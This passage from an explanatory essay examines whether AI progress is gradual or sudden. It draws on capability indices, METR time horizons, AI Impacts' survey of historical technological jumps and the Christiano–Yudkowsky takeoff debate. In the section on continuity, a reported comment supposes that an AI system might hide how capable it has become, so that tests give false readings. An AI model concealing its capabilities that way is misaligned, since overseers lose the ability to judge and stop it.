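# Gradual and step-change views of AI progress

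## What counts as a step, a gradient or a break in trend

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how it progresses. On the gradual view, AI improves along a long and fairly steady trend, with each new system adding a little to the last. On the step-change view, most progress comes from a few sudden advances, and the next one could make past experience a poor guide. The question matters for forecasting and policy because a steady trend leaves time to watch and adjust, while a sudden leap may not. It is hard to settle because two people can look at the same curve and disagree about whether it shows a leap or a trend.

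Computer-generated faces show how that happens. In 2014, generative adversarial networks (a type of neural network that learns to produce images) made poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 the pictures were close to photorealistic. The same facts fit either a leap or a trend. Anyone who saw only the earliest and latest pictures would reasonably call the change a leap. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), an essay on the pace of AI development, treats it as a trend, since no project was far ahead of the one before it. Each paper made minor improvements and used more computing power.

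### Five shapes

The simplest pattern is a gradient, a steady change in a measure with no single move large enough to stand out. The table uses made-up numbers to show a gradient, a jump in level, a break in slope, smooth acceleration and a threshold effect.

| Shape | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Jump in level | 10 | 11 | 12 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
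| Break in slope | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Smooth acceleration | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| Threshold effect: the cause | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Threshold effect: the result, which needs 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the jump series, the measure gains 8 points between years 3 and 4, as much as eight years would have brought at the earlier rate, and then goes back to gaining 1 a year. A jump like this, large against the earlier rate and made in one move, is a step change. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by a research group that studies the future of AI, sizes jumps in the same way, in years of earlier progress. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's.)

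A break in slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress. No single year in the series with this break looks remarkable, because a gain of 2 points where people expected 1 is easy to overlook. But the extra point recurs every year, so this series eventually catches up with the one that had a single jump. If both continue as they began, they meet at 26 in year 10, and the series with the break in slope is ahead from then on.

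In smooth acceleration, the yearly gain keeps growing, from 1 to 2 to 3, so there is no single date when the trend changed. With only a few data points, smooth acceleration is easy to mistake for a break in slope. Up to year 3, the rising series in the table differ by at most 1 point, so a measurement error of that size would hide the difference.

A threshold effect is a sudden change in results that occurs when a steadily rising quantity passes a required level. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which can improve a little every year but can't reach the next island until their range equals the distance to it. The same progress looks like a gradient when measured by the range of boats and like a step when measured by the number of islands settled.

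### Two measures of AI capability

All these series require a numerical measure of what is improving, and for AI, researchers have to construct one. They usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. But benchmarks often become too easy for new models within months, and a benchmark hard enough for new models gives every older model a score near zero. Two measures avoid this problem in different ways.

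The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The symbol σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α set to 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, two units better 88% and three units better 95%, so equal gains in capability raise the score by less and less as it nears 100%.

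A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The estimated capabilities of the best models rise roughly in a straight line over time, which is informative because the fit doesn't use release dates.

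Epoch AI publishes its index on a scale that puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a score means nothing by itself, but a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

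The other measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and related fields, the shortest about a second long and the longest about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. Then they had 13 models attempt the tasks, about eight times each, and fitted this formula for every model:

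probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon about 15 minutes. The same curve implies a success rate of roughly 20% on tasks of about four hours. So a model with a one-hour horizon would be expected to fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones.

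Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days from 2019 to early 2025 (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days). They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, gives 196 days for the whole period. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger set of tasks as nearly saturated, and a nearly saturated test cannot register even a large jump.

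### Four choices behind a verdict

Whether AI progress counts as a step, a gradient or a break in trend depends on which measure people use, how often they take it, whose AI they measure, and what scale they use for the graph.

Narrow measures jump more than broad ones, as AI Impacts illustrates with an example about scooters. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of earlier progress in a single day, but the total number of scooters across all brands hardly changed. Anyone who wants to find a discontinuity can therefore do so by narrowing the measure enough.

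There is also an economic argument that measures of value should change more smoothly than technical measures. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to build such a gun, and buyers would pay nearly a hundred times as much for it. Bullet speed might then jump while value for money barely changed. This argument is theoretical, and AI Impacts does not claim to know how well the historical record supports it.

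Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the horizontal axis. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on how people reason about AI, discusses AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that learned the board game Go. The jump in their playing strength looks much smaller when plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of calendar time. Part of the disagreement about AI is about which axis people have in mind. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, says he expects somebody to build a new system that learns along a much steeper curve, more than he expects leaps while a single system is learning. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that by a discontinuity she usually means something like one system doing much better than the previous one, and that a jump during training matters only if it makes the finished system much better than its predecessor.

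Whether a trend looks steady or accelerating can depend on the scale. A quantity that doubles every year (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) curves upwards more and more steeply on an ordinary graph, but it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The ECI behaves roughly like a logarithmic scale of METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that ratio held, models scoring 140, 145 and 150 might have horizons of one, two and four hours. The same models would show a gradient on the index and acceleration in hours. I doubt either scale is right for every purpose.

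A company that wants to replace paid hours of work has reason to track progress in hours, while a researcher comparing successive models may find the index more useful. Acceleration on a logarithmic scale is a stronger claim than acceleration on an ordinary scale, because it means the doubling time is shrinking.

The frequency of readings explains the case of the computer-generated faces, where one observer looked twice in four years and the other read every paper. AI models also arrive as separate releases, so even steady research would reach the public in steps. Companies can appear to progress faster just because they release models more often. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dealt with this by preparing each dataset in four ways. One of them draws a straight line between successive record-holders, so that extra releases carry no extra weight. The paper's main conclusions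 held in all four.

The last choice is between the frontier, meaning the best result achieved so far, and typical use. The ECI leans towards the frontier. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, explains that the index takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of thinking time. Most users will not have those settings. Suppose the best model goes from 100 to 200 on some scale in one day, and a tenth of all users switch to it each month. The frontier jumps at once, but the average user's model improves by 10 points a month for ten months. Typical use can also jump while the frontier stays still, as when a company moves all its customers overnight to a year-old model.

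### One large step or many small ones

A measure can grow fourfold in a year through one advance that multiplies it by four, or through about 28 advances of 5% each, one every 13 days (1.05^28 ≈ 3.9). The two histories look identical in yearly measurements, but weekly measurements would show a single large jump in the first and steps small enough to look like a smooth rise in the second.

The number of steps also affects how regular progress is from year to year. Suppose equal steps arrive randomly and independently, at a constant average rate of N a year. The number of steps in a year then has a variance of N, so its standard deviation (the usual distance from the average) is the square root of N. As a share of the average, that is 1 divided by the square root of N. The table applies this to growth that averages fourfold a year on a logarithmic scale.

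| Steps a year, on average | Size of each step | Usual variation in the number of steps | Growth one standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4x | 100% | 1x to 16x |
| 4 | 1.41x | 50% | 2x to 8x |
| 28 | 1.05x | 19% | 3.1x to 5.2x |
| 100 | 1.014x | 10% | 3.5x to 4.6x |

If steps came at random, averaging one a year, more than a third of years would bring no progress. With an average of a hundred a year, progress would be about the same in nearly every year, even though all of it still came from separate advances. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence against the importance of individual inventions.

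Real steps are unequal in size, which can make progress much more uneven than the number of steps suggests. Suppose a field averages one large step a year that supplies a doubling, and 50 small improvements that together supply another. Its progress varies by about 50%, as much as it would with four equal steps a year, because the large step accounts for most of the variation. Progress is also more uneven than the simple rule predicts when steps come in clusters, as when one new method makes a dozen others possible. A regular release schedule makes progress more even.

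Chance can also produce an apparent break in slope. At an average of four steps a year, about one year in four will have two steps or fewer, and about one in five will have six or more. If a year with two steps comes just before a year with six, annual growth rises from 2x to 8x, and observers will look for a cause even though the speed-up happened by chance.

A step is visible only if it is larger than the scatter of the measurements and far enough in time from other steps to be measured separately. A 5% improvement will not show up in readings that are off by 20%. If 28 such steps occur in a year, someone who measures once a quarter cannot pick out any one of them, because about seven fall in each quarter and together look like a single gain of 41%.

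Changes in slope are subject to the same difficulty, and Ho and colleagues tested how serious it is. They generated artificial benchmark scores that simulated a sudden speed-up in AI progress, then measured how soon their method detected it. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most, with an eightfold increase making detection take about four times as long, while the size of the speed-up made little difference. When the data contained no speed-up, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. On real data, it placed a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast, just under the factor of 2 that they had set as their criterion. Given the false alarms, that result alone is little more than a reason to look further.

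Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted later data. The candidates included a single straight line, a line with one break and several kinds of smooth acceleration. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models showed a jump in level and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. On the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. There is strong evidence that progress sped up on three of the measures, but much weaker evidence about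 the shape of the speed-up.

### Continuous, slow and predictable

People often conflate the claims that AI progress is continuous, that it is slow and that it is predictable, though none of these implies another. Progress is continuous if the measure passes through all the values between its old level and its new one. It is slow if the measure changes little in a given time, and predictable if extrapolating from earlier values would have given roughly the right result.

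Continuous progress can be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, without any discontinuity. Calling smooth progress "slow" has caused confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticises this usage and tentatively predicts that the smooth path will take less calendar time on average. Discontinuous progress can be slow. For example, a measure that jumps by 10% once every twenty years and otherwise stands still grows by an average of about half a per cent a year.

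Predictability is also separate from suddenness. A new bridge can cut a journey from an hour to five minutes, a jump that surprises nobody because the opening date has been known for years. A smooth curve can change slope without warning. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, although they chose that date because it made the forecast least accurate. Slow progress can be unpredictable too. If steps of 2% arrive at random, four a year on average, growth averages about 8% a year, but 4% in one year and 13% in another would not be unusual.

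Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions of "continuous". *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* calls AI development continuous if it roughly follows what people would have expected from past progress, which makes predictability part of the definition. *Continuity Assumptions* uses the mathematical sense, in which a true step has no values between its bottom and its top, while a steep slope has every value in between, though it may look like a step from a distance. Under the second definition, a development could surprise everyone and still be continuous.

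People disagree about whether the mathematical difference matters in practice. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that a slope, however steep, implies systems of intermediate ability, which developers can test and learn from before they build anything stronger. A commenter asked how this would help if a system went from the intelligence of a small child to far beyond any human in 24 hours. The author answered that developers who monitored the system during those hours could still stop the training partway. Another commenter doubted that they would know when to stop, since a system might hide how capable it had become. Both objections have force, but the second is harder to answer because more frequent testing does not help if the tests give false readings.

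## Large jumps in the history of technology

The frequency of large jumps in other technologies is a natural starting point for estimating how likely one is in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, found ten past jumps that each clearly equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

### How the survey measured a jump

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers asked for ideas on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward for good ones, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then took the cases one at a time and looked for a measure with historical data, such as how many pounds of cotton one person could clean of seeds in a day. They left about fifty suggestions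 unexamined or unfinished.

For each new data point, they worked out how long the earlier rate of progress would have taken to produce the same gain, and subtracted the time that had actually passed:

years of extra progress = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier gain per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been gaining 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses doublings instead of units. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. Because the calculation subtracts the time elapsed, a measure that stays flat for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once doesn't count as a jump.

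Estimating the earlier trend required more judgment than the arithmetic did. The researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly had another shape, and they leaned towards exponential growth when unsure. After two jumps in a row, they treated the faster pace as the new trend. A researcher then judged whether each jump was clearly outside the earlier trend or the data were too patchy to tell. AI Impacts calls the clear cases "robust".

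The survey covers 21 case studies and 38 trends.

| | All discontinuities | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

One event can move several measures, so the 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 that were both large and robust came from ten. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a summary from the same month as the survey's last major update, lists the same ten events. It gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of the text and 38 at the end, and its percentages match 38. It also divides the other 53 events into five that caused moderate but robust jumps and 48 whose earlier trends were too unclear for the jump to be remarkable.

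Even in this collection, most progress came in smaller steps. Large robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress on average, and 38% in trends that had at least one.

### The atomic bomb, an Atlantic flight and penicillin

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, by weight. The atomic bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The earlier fourfold gain amounts to one doubling every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT would take about 11 doublings, or 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates about 7,000 years. If the earlier progress was linear instead, the same rough figures give about 3 million years. The jump is enormous on either assumption, but its size in years depends heavily on the assumed trend.

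Nuclear weapons may not have been a jump in explosive force per dollar. AI Impacts found no clear sign that they did better than conventional weapons on this measure, although the cost estimates are very uncertain. This fits the argument that measures of value change more smoothly than technical measures. But explosive force per dollar is an imperfect measure of value, since an army may pay much more for a bomb that one aircraft can carry.

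Crossing the Atlantic shows how a jump can come from steady improvement. Ships were the fastest way across until the end of the First World War, and passenger liners had been getting a little faster for about eighty years. In 1919 two British airmen, Alcock and Brown, made the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in a modified bomber. It took about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years.

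Aircraft became faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, because they could not fly far enough to cross the ocean. As Grace points out, the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the best liners were averaging by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. (Even this favors the aircraft, because it compares a top speed with an average.) But the first aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. When aircraft finally had the range to cross, all those years of improvement entered the record on one day, through what is known as a threshold effect.

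Neither deaths from syphilis in the United States nor the number of cases shows a jump of even ten years from penicillin, although the drug was a famous breakthrough and syphilis was one of its main uses. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could plausibly have been in wide use. Doctors already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", and from a brief look at the medical literature Grace concluded that penicillin was not much more effective in patients who took it. It was much less unpleasant, so people were more likely to get treated. A measure that included the suffering caused by treatment might show a larger improvement, but there were no ready figures, and treatment was already improving very quickly.

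Neither of the survey's two AI measures showed a discontinuity. AlexNet, a neural network that was an important advance in image labelling in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its contest, though the contest had produced just two years of earlier results. The rating of the best chess program rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph.

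### What the ten large, robust jumps have in common

The table lists the ten events in order of date, with the circumstances that Grace describes.

| Event | Year | Measure | Extra years of progress | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Egypt's earliest colossal stone structure |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition, with too little demand |
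| First Atlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Second Atlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A new cable after years of failed attempts |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | A weapon meant to damage morale |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft range reached the width of the ocean |
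| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for weight | About 7,000 | New physics and a very large project |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rocket range reached another continent |
| Ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

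The ten jumps have no single circumstance in common. A newly discovered physical effect explains the bomb, and a surprising new class of materials explains the jump in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance only below a certain temperature. The Atlantic flight and the missile were threshold effects. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so crossing the Atlantic takes a launch speed of about 7,000 knots. Any missile that could cross was bound to be many times faster than the fastest aircraft. People who compared the trends for rockets and aircraft could have predicted the jump.

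The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun far exceeded earlier records on measures that few people had been trying to maximise. The gun fired a shell about 25 miles into the air, while the highest known earlier shot reached about one mile. But its payload was small, and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. Earlier armies may have been able to build such a gun but seen no reason to. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, never filled its holds, and eventually laid the second Atlantic telegraph cable.

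The atomic bomb combined more of these circumstances than any other case. It used a new source of energy, and by the time scientists understood that source, a huge effort to exploit it was already worthwhile. It depended on a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. The Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to build it, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. It is impossible to tell from one case which of these circumstances mattered most.

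Jumps also tended to come with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one such change, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. With the ceramic superconductor, gains went from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump would be a reason to expect further fast progress, rather than the return to the old rate that the simplest picture of a step implies. There are clear exceptions. Nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly 4,000 years, or a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty.

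A trend can also change slope without any jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year until jet-propelled cars arrived, and then by 164 a year. The records came so close together that none beat the previous one by ten years' worth of progress at the average rate over the whole history.

### Weaknesses of the survey

The researchers went looking for jumps, so the 32% of trends in which they found a large robust jump is weak evidence of how common such jumps are in technology generally. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound. The researchers studied many trends over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them, but this opposite bias is probably smaller. An earlier AI Impacts analysis, based on about five verified cases, called the rate of large jumps "extremely low". After the wider search, Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought,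 though still not that common.

Gaps in old records can make progress look more sudden than it was. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead, probably because records of the machines in between have not survived. The robustness test removes such cases, but it depends on one researcher's opinion. Most of the discontinuities date from after 1800, which could mean that large jumps became more common or just that record-keeping improved.

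Whether an invention counts as a large jump can depend on the measure used. The first Atlantic telegraph, which worked for about a month, took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts measured a message of 140 characters and found a jump of 2,085 years. If it had measured a long report, it would have found no progress. AI Impacts ruled out contrived measures, such as the amount of seltzer delivered to one street, but it generally chose a measure after somebody had suggested that a particular invention was a jump.

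The measured size of a jump depends just as much on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was linear or exponential. Royal Navy ships, which stood in for all ships because the data were better, followed a roughly hyperbolic curve, in which the doubling time shrinks towards zero as a fixed date approaches. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The curve fitted past data better than the usual linear and exponential trends, but it could not hold for long because it implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s.

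Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them hard to detect in fast-moving fields. A quantity that doubles every year has to grow 1,024-fold at once to jump ten years ahead. METR's time horizon, which doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, would have to grow about 400,000-fold. In a discussion of the survey when the language model GPT-3 was new, a commenter imagined a secret AI project that cost 10,000 times as much as the largest existing ones. At the rate of growth at the time, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. The absence of discontinuities in AI therefore doesn't rule out changes that most people would call sudden.

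Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and enough variables, researchers can make almost any development look continuous, because a few specialists were tracking some measure as it rose. The commenter proposed asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other large groups, and gave the example of how European ships looked to the Aztecs. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes "continuous" to mean "harmless", but it is less damaging to the survey, which found many jumps.

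### A count that did not start from jumps

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid selection bias. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had contained a discontinuity. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called the discontinuity "big" for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%).

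Sempere's method didn't require numerical data, so he could include technologies that AI Impacts had to leave out, but his verdicts rest on his own impressions. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many. An AI Impacts researcher compared the two lists and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust.

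Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 big cases would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 out of 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up. He thought the stricter test excluded some real jumps, such as the fall in book prices after printing arrived in Europe. For technologies other than printing that had a big jump, he counted the years from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if later, until the jump. The average wait was 88 years, which implies about a 1% chance of a jump each year.

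The two counts, 32% and 10%, are closer than they look, because the higher figure comes from trends picked because they seemed likely to show jumps. Neither is the chance of a jump at a particular time. A technology with a 24% chance of a big jump at some point in its history has a much smaller chance of one in any given decade, and many arguments about AI concern the few years around human-level ability. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large robust jump to about 30%, at perhaps 2% a year if it happens, but said he had not derived these numbers in a principled way.

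### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the argument from crowded fields

The history of technology was also part of a long argument about AI "takeoff" between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the speed of takeoff among the main points that still divide forecasters.

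In a 2018 article, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts quotes a similar condition, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring far faster growth than any in living memory, but people would see several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme period. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, though he gave a fast one about a one in three chance.

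Christiano's main argument is about competition. If better AI is worth a lot of money, many groups will try to build it. A slightly worse version is usually easier to make and still very valuable, so somebody will build and sell it first. Anyone able to raise a large sum for a system that could take over the world would face rivals who had spent half as much six months earlier on a system that could transform it. By the time the most powerful system arrives, competitors will already have made most of the gains, so it will be only a modest improvement. Christiano accepts that progress can jump on measures nobody is working to improve. He thinks this happened when humans evolved from apes, because evolution was not selecting for the abilities that set humans apart.

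The survey gives this argument some support. The 16 trends that measured features of products, such as a ship's size, contained 73 of the 88 discontinuities. The six that came closer to measuring a product's main purpose, such as cotton cleaned per person per day, contained two, neither of them large. Three measures that accounted for cost contained none, although Grace warns that jumps in those would have been hard to detect. The Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern* fit Christiano's argument especially well. But the researchers didn't measure how much effort went into each trend, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question.

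A crowded field can also miss a large gain if everyone believes there is nothing to find. By the 1980s, physicists had studied superconductors for over seventy years, and their leading theory seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. A ceramic reached roughly that limit in 1986, and a related material passed 90 degrees the following year. Governments at war were intensely interested in explosives, yet nuclear energy became a realistic option only after a discovery in basic physics. Competition removes only the large gains that people know how to look for. The history of other technologies can't show whether general intelligence depends on an idea that nobody has thought of.

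Yudkowsky replied in a written exchange with Christiano in September 2021. He accepted that every powerful system has weaker predecessors, but denied that the predecessors have nearly as much effect. He argued that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their successful aircraft did not fly at a fifth of its speed. He also said that no bomb just before the atomic bomb used most of the same ideas and did a tenth of the damage, and that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

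When flying was new in 1903, aircraft covered only hundreds of feet. They didn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, after a long series of improvements. This supports Christiano's expectation that early versions of a technology are weak and improve gradually. It also supports Yudkowsky's claim that gradual technical progress doesn't have to produce gradual effects, because the improvements had no effect on the Atlantic record until it jumped in 1919.

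The bomb is much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky. He illustrated the mechanism with nuclear reactors, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, almost no neutrons are left after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001 times as large, a difference of only 0.2%, their number grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky argued that AI systems able to improve themselves might behave in the same way, with only a month or even an hour between mediocre and great self-improvement. The physics shows that such thresholds exist, but not that AI research has one, and none of the survey's other nine large, robust jumps involved a chain reaction.

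Christiano had argued that by the time people drop out of a process altogether, they will be adding little to it, so their removal will change little. Yudkowsky answered in a single line that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses, or how machines replaced people at Go. He is right that a car does not use a horse even in a minor role. But he gave no figures for how quickly transport improved during the change, and the survey has no trend for it, so the example does little to settle whether the results come suddenly.

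Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump that Google DeepMind's Go programs represented, and in a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky he asked whether neural networks would even show up on a graph of chess programs over time. He expected progress in Go to look regular after accounting for the change from lone programmers to a large, well-funded team. Such a leap becomes harder as a field gets more crowded, and he expected companies to be spending enormous sums by the time AI became really powerful. In another exchange with Christiano, in November 2021, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero as a counterexample from a field where DeepMind had already made a substantial effort. The program was said to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought this claim, if true, contradicted Christiano's view of modern AI outright.

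Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether economic growth would reveal a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow-moving institutions to keep AI from adding much to world output until a system became powerful enough to get around them. On that view, AI could improve steadily for years and still fail Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff. Christiano did think a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

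## Steam power: one invention and many improvements

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether gradual technical progress has gradual effects. Steam power is a useful case because historians have measured both the progress and its effects over more than a century. They know how much work engines got from their coal, which jobs engines could do, and roughly how much steam added to British economic growth.

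### Fuel efficiency

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine, to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the air outside pushed a piston into the resulting vacuum. The engine heated and cooled the whole cylinder on every stroke, so it burned a lot of coal. This hardly mattered at a coal mine, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, had to bring their coal by sea from Wales.

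Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari (2001) traces how duty rose in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*. John Smeaton built a small model of Newcomen's engine and varied one part at a time until he found the best proportions. In 1772 he built an engine with a duty of 9.45 million, nearly twice the previous best. James Watt had meanwhile patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. Watt's engines reached 18 million at first and 26 million once he had settled the design.

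Watt's patent expired in 1800, and for the next decade Cornish mine owners neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly that listed each engine's design, operation and duty. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a Cornish engine that used high-pressure steam, and he let anyone copy it. At high pressure, an engine can take in steam for only part of the stroke, and the steam then expands and pushes the piston the rest of the way.

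In an 1844 treatise that Nuvolari quotes, the engineer William Pole reported that changes since 1821 had raised the average duty from 28 million to over 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. Engineers had used higher pressures, enlarged the boilers, improved the pumps and taken great care not to waste heat. Pole found it hard to say when each improvement was made or who made it.

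The table divides the whole rise into five stages and calculates their shares on a logarithmic scale.

| Stage | Duty of the best engines, in millions | Improvement | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeaton's adjustments to Newcomen's design | About 5 to 9.45 | 1.9x | 21% |
| Watt's separate condenser | 9.45 to 18 | 1.9x | 21% |
| Watt's later refinements | 18 to 26 | 1.4x | 12% |
| Cornish engines up to 1821, including high-pressure steam | 26 to 47 | 1.8x | 20% |
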